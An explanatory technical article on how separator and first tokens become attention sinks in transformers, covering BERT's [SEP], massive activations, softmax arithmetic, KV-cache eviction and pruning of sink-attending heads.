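# Separator Tokens as Attention Hubs in Transformers: How They Form and What They Do to Retrieval

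## What is a separator token, and what could make it a hub?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special symbols. It builds a representation of each token by repeatedly mixing in information from the others, through a step called attention. For each token, attention divides a total weight of one among the tokens in view, and tokens with larger weights contribute more, other things being equal.

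Much of that attention weight goes to separators, which are tokens that mark a boundary between pieces of text. Examples include a full stop, a line break, a colon, and the special token [SEP], which divides two passages in the input of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A full stop means little by itself, so it isn't obvious why it receives so much weight. The tokens that attend to it may get nothing from it, which is useful when there is nothing to retrieve. They may instead all get the same marker, or a summary of the sentence that the full stop ends. What a model can retrieve from its context, meaning the text it is given, differs between these cases, and we can only tell them apart by working through how attention is computed.

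### How attention moves information

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed toy transformers with at most two layers. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An ordinary layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone.

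The attention part consists of several heads that run side by side and add up their results. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. From the residual vector at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors using matrices fixed in training. The query encodes what to match from this position, the key encodes what queries can match here, and the value holds what this position hands over when a match occurs. For the token at position t, the head compares t's query with the key of each token j and obtains an attention logit:

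zⱼ = (qₜ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions in a query or key. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. The head then multiplies o by the output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t.

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs. Words that are not nouns have no such link, and the head puts most of their attention weight on [SEP].

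Concentrating attention on one token isn't necessarily harmful. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads, which its queries and keys determine, is separate from what it picks up there, which depends on the values and the output matrix. A token can therefore have a key that draws nearly all of a head's attention and a value that adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Most models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT has no such mask, so every token can attend to the whole input.

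### Which tokens count as separators

BERT's input begins with a special token, [CLS], and has another, [SEP], after each passage. Both exist only to give the input its structure. In generative models, the separators are mostly ordinary text, such as full stops and line breaks, and which of them attract heavy attention can vary even between sizes of the same model. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens with a few abnormally large values in the residual stream, and found that attention concentrates on these tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token of the text had such values. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break did too. In LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, the tokens also included commas and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

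Other separators come from whoever writes the prompt. A colon divides a label from its content, and a line break or a space divides one worked example from the next. The choice between such example delimiters can heavily affect performance, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). Chat models receive special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Models that accept images often have delimiter tokens around each one.

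The BOS token, which many models place at the start of every sequence, resembles separator tokens and often draws more attention than any of them. But under a causal mask it attends only to itself in every layer, because no tokens come before it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses this fact in a proof, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) concludes from it that other tokens never update the first token's representation. The BOS token therefore has the same vectors whether a recipe or a contract follows it, while a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it and incorporate some of that information.

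Every position can attend to the BOS token, but only the positions after a separator can attend to it. There are also usually many separators, each next to its own stretch of text. In models that take several images, *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) found that the delimiters draw heavy attention, much as the first token does, but act mainly within their own image.

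Whether a special token can gather information from other tokens depends on the attention mask as well as on the symbol. BERT's [CLS] stands first but can still gather from the whole input, because the mask lets it attend to later tokens. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) packed thousands of documents into one context and trained a model to name the document that answers a query. Each document opens with a beginning-of-sequence token, followed by a code, a colon and the text. Document tokens can attend only within their own document, so the opening token cannot read anything before it, even though it sits between two documents like any separator.

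### Splitting a head's output in two

Pick one separator, s, and write its share of a head's output apart from the rest:

o = aₛvₛ + Σ aⱼvⱼ, with the sum running over all tokens except s

Sun and colleagues use this split to isolate the tokens on which attention concentrates. A small rearrangement makes it more telling. Divide every remaining weight by 1 − aₛ, so that the weights on the other tokens again add up to one, and call the resulting mix of values c. Then

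o = aₛvₛ + (1 − aₛ)c

The vector c is what the head would have output from the same queries and keys without the separator. The actual output lies on the line between c and the separator's value vₛ, at a point set by the weight aₛ. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the second term for the case where the first token absorbs the attention, and treats 1 − aₛ as a gate that is close to one when the head is active and close to zero when it is dormant. The equation holds for any vₛ. The separator's effects besides gating depend on what vₛ contains, and there are three cases.

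If vₛ is near zero, the separator is a resting place, because the first term almost vanishes and the output is a scaled-down c. Elhage and colleagues noticed this in induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* builds an exact version by hand, in which the idle head of each pair attends to the BOS token, whose value is zero wherever it would matter. Trained models only approximate this, and how closely they do so can be checked by measuring the size of the separator's vector after the output matrix, multiplied by its attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced that measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* because a large weight on a tiny vector contributes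 little.

If vₛ is substantial but the same from text to text, the separator can act as a label. Within a single text, every token that attends to s receives a multiple of the same vector, because s has only one value vector per head. This is also true of a store, but a label's vₛ stays the same when the text changes. Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and found that the contribution from the first word and the first full stop was nearly identical at every position and very similar across other inputs. They call this contribution a bias, meaning a constant that the model adds regardless of input. A constant that reaches all tokens equally doesn't distinguish any of them. It becomes a label when only some tokens attend to the separator, since later layers can then tell those tokens from the rest.

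If vₛ depends on the text before the separator, the separator is a store, and attending to it retrieves information about that text indirectly. Clark and colleagues considered this reading for BERT's [SEP] but favoured the resting place. Fu and colleagues, citing earlier work on punctuation in generative models, accept that punctuation tokens often collect information from the text before them and so "cannot always serve as pure attention dumps". Under a causal mask, a BOS token can be a resting place or a label but never a store of the text, for the reason given above. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, cites recent work arguing that the attention-absorbing token carries structured, global information that shapes the output. For a fixed first token in a causal model, such information would have to come from training rather than from the input.

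An attention map looks the same in all three cases. Interventions on the value vector do not:

| Role | Value vector vₛ | If an experimenter sets vₛ to zero | If an experimenter swaps in vₛ from another text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting place | near zero | little changes | little changes |
| Label | constant across texts | the mark is gone | little changes |
| Store | depends on earlier text | the stored content is gone | content from the other text arrives |

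Each head has its own value matrix, so a token can be a resting place for attention in one head and play a different role in another. An experiment by Fu and colleagues on the first token suggests that this happens. They set the token's value to zero in Qwen3-8B and measured the average score over nine benchmarks. The score stayed at 70.4 when they did this only in heads that gave the token more than 0.75 of their attention on average. When they did it in every head, the score fell to 64.1, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is fair for the larger Qwen3-14B (66.9 to 65.9) but hardly for Qwen3-8B. The first token behaves as a resting place in the heads that attend to it most, but some of the other heads evidently depend on its value.

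### "Sink" and "hub"

Researchers usually call a token that receives a lot of attention an attention sink, but their definitions differ. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines sinks as the few tokens that consistently receive a disproportionate amount of attention. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as a token that receives very high attention and carries very little information. Under the second definition, a token that stores information cannot be a sink, however much attention it receives.

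Either usage is legitimate, but the narrower one invites a circular argument, because it excludes informative tokens from the start and so guarantees that every sink found is uninformative. The survey's formula for detecting sinks does not enforce the second condition anyway. It adds up the attention a token receives and checks whether the sum exceeds some multiple of the average. The survey gives 1,000 as an example multiple. Since the attention from each token sums to one, the average received is always exactly one, and at that setting no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could contain a sink.

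The wider definition doesn't specify what the token passes on, which needs evidence. "Hub" is an even broader term for any token that many others attend to and that thereby affects what they, or later layers, receive. It includes a token that serves as a resting place for attention, because attending to that token reduces what the head delivers from all the others.

### What a separator does to the other weights

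Suppose a head can attend to three content tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's attention weight. Adding a separator with a logit of 4, whose exponential is 54.60, raises the sum to 65.71.

| Token | Logit | Weight without separator | Weight with separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First content token | 2 | 0.665 | 0.112 |
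| Second content token | 1 | 0.245 | 0.041 |
| Third content token | 0 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Separator | 4 | none | 0.831 |

The separator takes 83% of the attention, and each content token keeps about a sixth of the weight it had. The first content token still has 2.7 times the weight of the second, and the second 2.7 times that of the third, because the ratio of any two content tokens' weights is exp(z₁ − z₂), which does not depend on the separator's logit. Gollapudi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for an artificial sink, a learned number that enters the softmax denominator and has no value vector. They show that the sink multiplies all the other weights by one common factor.

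The factor depends on the content. If the separator's logit were 6 instead of 4, the three content tokens would share less than 3% of the attention. But if it stayed at 4 and a good match raised the best content token's logit from 2 to 6, the content tokens would get 88% of the attention. A separator with a high, steady logit works as a threshold, so content tokens get little attention unless one of them matches strongly.

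Turning a head down reduces what it adds to the residual stream, which already holds other information and which other heads also write to, but it doesn't change the ratios between the head's attention weights, so the head is no better at picking out the right token. The retrieval model of Gollapudi and colleagues offers a rough test. With 10,000 documents in context and web-search queries from MS MARCO, the model ranked the right document in its top five for 0.2% of queries. A version with a learned sink reached 9.0%, and a version that multiplied the logits by a factor growing with the number of documents reached 44.5%. Multiplying the logits does change the ratios. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the ratio of the first token's weight to the second's from 2.7 to 7.4. Each version was trained separately and so had its own queries and keys, which may account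 for some of the sink's modest gain.

The discussion so far covers one head at one position, but a layer combines many heads, and a separator can change the balance between them. Suppose a second head has the opposite preferences, with weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 on the same three tokens, and gives the separator no attention. Without the separator, the first and third tokens tie at 0.755 when the two heads' weights are added. If the separator draws attention away from the three tokens in the first head only, the third token leads by 0.680 to 0.202, although neither head has changed its ranking. (Adding the weights assumes that the heads pass on vectors of similar size.) *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) interprets sinks as a learned gate that balances heads in this way. In its experiments, sinks disappeared from models with an explicit, input-dependent gate on each head, but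 persisted in models with a single gate per token.

Within one head, a separator controls how much the head retrieves from the content. If changing a separator reverses which of two content tokens the head attends to more, the queries or keys must have changed. That can easily happen in the next layer, which computes its queries and keys from residual vectors that now include whatever the tokens received from the separator, whether a label or stored text.

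## How much attention do separators receive, and does it matter to the output?

In 2019, Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each at most 128 tokens long and made of two consecutive paragraphs, and measured where every head's attention went. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it went to [SEP]. This is over thirty times what an even split would give, since [SEP] occurs twice in a segment and would receive about 1/64 of the attention in a 128-token segment. Heads in early layers attended heavily to [CLS] instead, and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. A second version of BERT, trained on lower-cased text, showed a similar pattern, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

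"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) considers two explanations for why heads attend to [SEP]. [SEP] might aggregate information about its segment for other heads to read. Or attending to [SEP] might be a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, which a head falls back on when its function doesn't apply. To aggregate a segment, [SEP] would have to attend broadly across it, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. This is evidence against aggregation but doesn't rule it out, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so a few percent per head could accumulate over several layers.

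In their second test, Clark and colleagues computed a gradient for each attention weight, which measures how fast BERT's training loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Heads start attending heavily to [SEP] at about layer 5, and from there on its gradients are close to zero. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's outputs.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output o. The gradient for the weight on [SEP] is then

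∂L/∂aₛ = g · vₛ

The gradient test varies aₛ, the attention weight on the separator, while holding every other weight fixed. A small gradient means that the value vector vₛ is small or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. But attention weights sum to one, so in a running model a larger aₛ reduces the weights on the other tokens. If those weights keep their relative proportions, the output changes at the rate vₛ − c, where c is what the head would output without the separator. When vₛ is near zero, that rate is close to −c, which can be large. The gradient test therefore shows that BERT makes little use of [SEP]'s value vector, but the amount of attention on [SEP] may still matter.

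### Effective attention

A later method makes the first of those findings exact. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) uses a decomposition that Brunner and colleagues published a year earlier. A head's output is AV, where A is the matrix of its attention weights, with one row per attending token, and V is the matrix of its value vectors. If there are more tokens than dimensions in a value vector, some nonzero row vectors x satisfy xV = 0. Adding such an x to a row of A changes the attention map but not the output. BERT-base has 64-dimensional value vectors, so with 128 tokens there are at least 64 linearly independent choices of x. Effective attention is what remains of A after projecting all such components out of its rows.

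Suppose a head has three tokens whose values are single numbers: 0 for [SEP], and 1 and 2 for two words. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 0.3. The effective weights are 0, 0.06 and 0.12, which give the same output. [SEP] has no effective weight because its value is zero. The two words had equal attention weights, but the second has twice the effective weight of the first. The effective weights sum to 0.18 rather than one, and in other cases they can be negative. Effective attention therefore describes which values reached the output, but is a poor guide to how the head distributed its attention.

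Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on five language-understanding tasks and compared its ordinary and effective attention maps. They used a neural network to sort the maps by pattern. One pattern, a vertical stripe, means that most tokens attend to the same token, usually a delimiter. On a paraphrase task, stripes made up 31.8% of ordinary maps and 13.0% of effective ones. On sentiment classification, the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. These percentages are rough because the network was trained only on ordinary maps, and because two of the tasks in the published table share four of their five ordinary-attention figures, which may be a copying error. A more direct measurement gave a similar result. In the final layer, [SEP] was among the two token types to which [CLS] attended most on four of the five tasks. Under effective attention, it kept that position only on sentiment classification.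 Attention to punctuation also fell.

The effective weight on [CLS] didn't shrink in these models, so its value vector evidently contributes something to the output that the other tokens' values don't make redundant. Sun and Marasović link this to fine-tuning, which trains the model to make its prediction from the [CLS] position, whereas they associate [SEP] with pretraining. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because one of BERT's pretraining tasks also uses [CLS], to predict whether the second passage follows the first. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of each token's weighted value vector on Wikipedia text and found small contributions from [SEP], punctuation and [CLS]. The two studies used different methods and differently trained models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

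The three-token example also shows that effective attention misses a token's effect on the other tokens' weights. [SEP] has an effective weight of zero, but removing it from the softmax raises the two words' weights to 0.5 each and increases the output fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5.

### In decoder models, the first token takes the largest share

Decoders, the causally masked models that generate text, concentrate attention even more, mostly on the first token. In a 15-billion-parameter model measured by Qiu and colleagues, the first token received 46.7% of all attention averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

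Separators later in the text receive less attention, and how much they receive depends on the model. *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) found that special tokens and punctuation together receive more attention than any other type of token in a decoder with 1.2 billion parameters, but it didn't separate the two. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 model families and found that in six of them, uninformative tokens anywhere in a text can turn into weaker sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B this happens after layer 22, about where the first token's share of attention is lowest, which suggests that the later sinks compensate for it. Some of these sinks last for two layers and others for 22. The paper leaves open whether they affect the generated text.

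Position matters less in some other models. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they appear. It also reports that punctuation receives attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data.

### Dropping the first tokens breaks generation

The clearest evidence that a decoder can depend on a sink came from an attempt to save memory. During text generation, the KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it grows with every token. An obvious way to limit its size is a sliding window that keeps only the most recent keys and values. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly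 the number of equally likely options for the next token under the model's predictions.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model failed as soon as the first tokens left the window, but keeping four of them fixed the problem. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so Xiao and colleagues inferred that the first tokens matter mainly because of their position. They used this fix in a method called StreamingLLM, which ran stably over four million tokens. StreamingLLM doesn't extend the model's memory, because it still discards everything between the first four tokens and the recent window.

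The damage varied widely between models. On a longer text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,359.95 with the sliding window, against 9.59 with four initial tokens restored. The figures were 460.29 and 14.99 for MPT-7B, but only 17.90 and 12.12 for Falcon-7B. Models that don't generate from left to right may depend very little on their sinks. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the strongest sinks caused only minor losses in earlier experiments on masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over repeated passes and let tokens attend in both directions.

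### Useless as content, needed for normalisation

Xiao and colleagues explain the failure by the softmax denominator. The first token contributes a very large term to it, and when the term disappears, all the other weights grow. The formula o = aₛvₛ + (1 − aₛ)c shows by how much. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on a token with a value of zero:

| Intervention | Head's output in general | With aₛ = 0.95 and vₛ = 0 |
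|---|---|---|
| None | aₛvₛ + (1 − aₛ)c | 0.05c |
| Set the token's value to zero | (1 − aₛ)c | 0.05c |
| Drop the token's key and value from the cache | c | c |
| Set the whole head's output to zero | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the separator's value vector doesn't change the output in this example, so the token contributes no content. Removing the token entirely makes the output twenty times larger. The head's output was close to zero because no token in the context was relevant to it. Without the separator, the attention weights on the irrelevant tokens are scaled up to sum to one, and the head outputs a mixture of their values. This happens in many heads and layers at once, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

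The cache experiment can't establish this account alone, because dropping a token removes its value as well as its key. Line breaks at the start could have restored a constant vector that later layers rely on, as well as the missing term in the denominator. A sink with no value would help separate these effects, and Xiao and colleagues tested something close to that when they trained three models, each with 160 million parameters. The first was standard. For the second, they added 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as an extra token whose key and value are both zero. The third began every training text with a learned sink token. With one initial token in the cache, the three had perplexities of 18.49, 19.90 and 18.01, and with four tokens all were close to 18. The learned token was therefore enough by itself, while the model with the added constant still needed more initial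 tokens.

This might mean that the sink's value matters, or equally that the constant was too weak. Adding 1 is the same as adding a token whose logit is always zero, which a few content tokens with high logits easily outweigh, while a learned key can produce whatever logit the head needs. The design of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models fits the second reading. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes a trainable number in each head's denominator, with no value attached.

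The standard 160-million-parameter model was also the most robust to losing its initial tokens. Without them, its perplexity rose only to 27.87, while the perplexity of the model with the learned sink rose to 1,235 because that model had learned to rely on one dedicated token.

If heads attend to the first token to reduce their own output, they should stop when they have another way to do it. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate that depends on the input, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the drop in attention in models of about one million parameters, so it may depend on scale. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing the normalisation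 eliminates sinks but harms performance or stability, whereas explicit gates reduce the reliance on sinks without that harm. Both results fit the idea that models need the scaling that sinks provide.

Reducing attention to separators mildly may work better than reducing it as far as possible. Kobyzev and colleagues compared the mean scores of three 1.2-billion-parameter decoders on eight benchmarks. The standard decoder scored 47.2. A Differential Transformer, which subtracts one attention map from another and often gives the first token a negative weight, scored 47.6. Their own design scored 48.9. It averages several sets of logits before the softmax, which reduces attention to special tokens and punctuation more mildly. The designs differ in other ways too, so the gain can't be attributed to the milder reduction alone.

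### Removing the heads that attend to a sink

If a head puts nearly all its attention on a token whose value vector is near zero, deleting the head should barely affect the output, as the last row of the table implies. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), using models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families. They scored each head by its average attention to the BOS token and then removed heads one at a time. Removing high-scoring heads left accuracy on MMLU, the academic exam, close to normal, while removing low-scoring ones sometimes reduced it. But Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and removing any one of them usually has little effect.

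Removing many at once is a harder test. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average over eight multiple-choice tasks fell only from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. Gemma-3-12B lost much less on GSM8K, falling from 0.715 to 0.667. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several passages, Qwen3-4B fell from 0.128 to 0.084 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.108 to 0.093, but the comparison is weak because even the intact models scored so low. At a ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

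Sok and colleagues call these heads "dumping grounds", and removing them does hurt performance less than removing heads chosen by the size of their weights. But the study defines a BOS sink head partly by how little its removal affects performance, which builds the conclusion into the definition. It also measured attention on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A head that contributes little there may well contribute more to a written calculation, which would explain why GSM8K scores fell so much more.

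Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, avoided that problem by choosing which heads to switch off separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could switch off an average of 12.2% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with only 4.6% when they chose heads by attention to the first token. The 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever of 11 other criteria worked best for each model. The criterion that most often worked best was the size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. This makes sense because a head can output almost nothing by spreading its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors, and measuring only attention to the first token would miss such a head.

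First-token attention performed worst in the OLMo-2 models, where it identified between 0.4% and 2.1% of heads as removable. This is weak evidence about heads dominated by a sink, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 7.7% of attention on the first token to select 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model on MMLU. Most heads above such a threshold may place most of their attention on other tokens.

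Some sink heads matter to the output. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in the Pythia models by how much removing each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads attended to the first token from every position, especially early in training. If such a head carries almost no content from other tokens, its effect must come from the first token's value, which makes that token a candidate for the label role rather than a resting place. The study excluded these heads from its main analysis, so it doesn't establish what they contribute.

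### What learned gates say about punctuation

Researchers can also use gates to rate tokens instead of heads. *What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) added gates to a one-billion-parameter Llama model to find out which tokens could skip which layers. Each gate scales what an attention or feed-forward module adds to the residual stream at a token's position. Training penalises high gate values, so a gate should stay high only where the update is useful. In a short arithmetic problem, the BOS token and the punctuation marks had some of the highest gate values in every layer. Averaged over three datasets, the BOS token had the highest gate value in the vocabulary.

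Laitenberger and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that models send surplus attention to meaningless tokens, since gates should rate a redundant token low. But the differences are small. The BOS token led the next-highest token by about 0.01. In one layer they examined, there was a similar gap between tokens that skipped the layer and tokens that didn't, about 1.5% of an update. The evidence on punctuation comes from a map of a single problem, and the averaged ranking was nearly flat below the BOS token.

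More importantly, these gates measure how much the model depends on updates to the BOS token itself, not how much attention other tokens pay to it. The BOS token would need those updates even if it were only a resting place for attention. A token can draw attention from almost every position only if its key matches almost every query, and the head computes that key from a residual vector built up by earlier layers. Scaling down the updates could therefore weaken the sink even if its value vector contributes nothing.

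## Which properties of queries and keys draw attention to a separator?

The logit a separator needs to become a sink depends on the competition. Suppose a sink has logit z and n other tokens each have a logit of 0, so that each adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. The sink's share of the attention is

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + n)

and solving for z gives

z = ln(np / (1 − p))

To take 90% of the attention against 1,000 tokens, a sink therefore needs a logit of ln(9,000), or about 9.1.

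| Other tokens | Logit for a 50% share | Logit for a 90% share | Logit for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |

Making the text ten times longer adds only 2.3 to the logit a sink needs to keep the same share of attention. The attention weights depend on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the sinks' logits were only slightly positive, while many of the others were negative. The gap between the sink and the rest must be wider if the other logits vary, because the few high ones enlarge the softmax denominator. If they follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the sink's logit must be 2 points higher than if they were all 0.

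An attention logit is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, divided by √d. A long key isn't enough to keep a separator's logit above those of other tokens, because if the key points in an arbitrary direction, its logit will be very high for some queries and very low for others. The key must also point, in every text, in a direction with which nearly all of the head's queries align. In many decoders, a few enormous values in the residual stream produce such a key.

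### An early layer writes a few enormous values

Sun and colleagues call a value in the residual stream a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A text has at most four, in two fixed dimensions out of 4,096, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

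Sun and colleagues tested whether these values matter by setting them to zero where they first appear. The model's perplexity became infinite, and its mean accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each value with its average over 100 other texts, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity did not change. LLaMA2-7B therefore needs these values, but they act as a constant bias and carry no information about the text.

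*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* works out how the feed-forward part of layer 2 produces them. This part multiplies pairs of linear functions of its input, which makes each output roughly quadratic. In the dimensions with massive activations, a single direction s dominates the quadratic, and the output in dimension k is approximately

λₖ · D · cos²(s, x)

Here x is the token's input vector, D is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and λₖ is a fixed gain. The cosine is squared, so a token with a cosine of 0.8 gets 64 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. The affected dimensions share the direction s, so they spike together in fixed proportions. Near the end of the network, another block cancels these spikes by writing values of the opposite sign.

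The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns it toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but few did at later positions.

This amplifier produces massive activations efficiently, but they can also form without it. The same study trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a short text received over 30% of the attention on average. In the standard design, the share was 46.0% and the largest activation was 3,818. In a version built only of attention layers, the share was 73.9% and the largest activation, which accumulated over several layers, was 637.

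In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activation to a single layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the learned scales in normalisation enlarge the first token's vector and the feed-forward part then amplifies it further. But in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the massive activation builds up in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the early layers shrink the other tokens' vectors instead.

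### Normalisation turns the vector into a constant

Most current decoders rescale each residual vector to a standard length before computing queries, keys and values. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √D. (A learned scale for each dimension follows, which the next matrix can absorb.)

Suppose a token has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two of 4,096 dimensions and 0.2 in all the others. After RMSNorm, the two large values are about 55 and 32, and the rest are about 0.004. If another token's two large values are only a third as big, 867 and 500, they also become about 55 and 32. The two tokens' vectors had very different lengths, and perhaps different histories, but they are nearly the same when they enter the attention layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* confirms this in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ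 before layer 2 processes them and have cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

The key matrix then maps this vector to a key. Because the vector has only two large entries, the key is approximately 55 times one row of the matrix plus 32 times another, whatever the text. In practice, such keys occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space.

The value comes from the same vector, so it is nearly constant too. This limits how well a separator with massive activations can store information about the text. RMSNorm would raise the entries of an ordinary token to 1 if they were all about 0.2, but in the token with massive activations, entries of that size end up at 0.004, so the information they carry is about 235 times weaker. Even a head that gives this token 90% of its attention receives that information about as strongly as it would from an ordinary token with a weight of 0.4%.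 The information is still in the residual stream, though, and regains its normal strength in the last layers, once the massive activations are gone.

A constant value vector needn't be zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as other tokens' and pointed slightly away from them. Depending on how later layers respond, the first token therefore acts as either a weak label or an imperfect way for a head to add nothing to its output.

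### Queries that share a direction

A constant key produces a sink only if the queries point toward it. To see what this demands of the weights, write the logit in terms of the normalised residual vectors xₜ (the attending token) and xₛ (the sink):

zₛ = xₜᵀ M xₛ / √d, with M = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K matter here only through their product M. Suppose M contains a part of rank one, σuwᵀ, where u and w are directions of length one and σ is a strength. This part adds

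σ (u · xₜ)(w · xₛ) / √d

to the logit. Let u point along a component that all attending tokens have in common, so that u · xₜ is about the same number for each of them. Let w point along the massive activations. Then w · xₛ is about √D for a sink, or 64 in LLaMA2-7B, and close to 0 for most other tokens. The result is a fixed bonus for sinks, which doesn't depend on what the attending token means.

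With d = 128 and a shared component of size 10, a strength of σ = 0.16 is enough for a gap of 9.1. This uses one of the head's 128 dimensions and leaves the rest for matching content. In a head with eight dimensions, it would use an eighth of the capacity. This may be why, in the 7-billion-parameter models of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, shrinking the heads from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.1%. Smaller heads also reduced the model's total attention capacity, but even with the total fixed, the share fell from 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 dimensions to 11.0% with 512 heads of 8.

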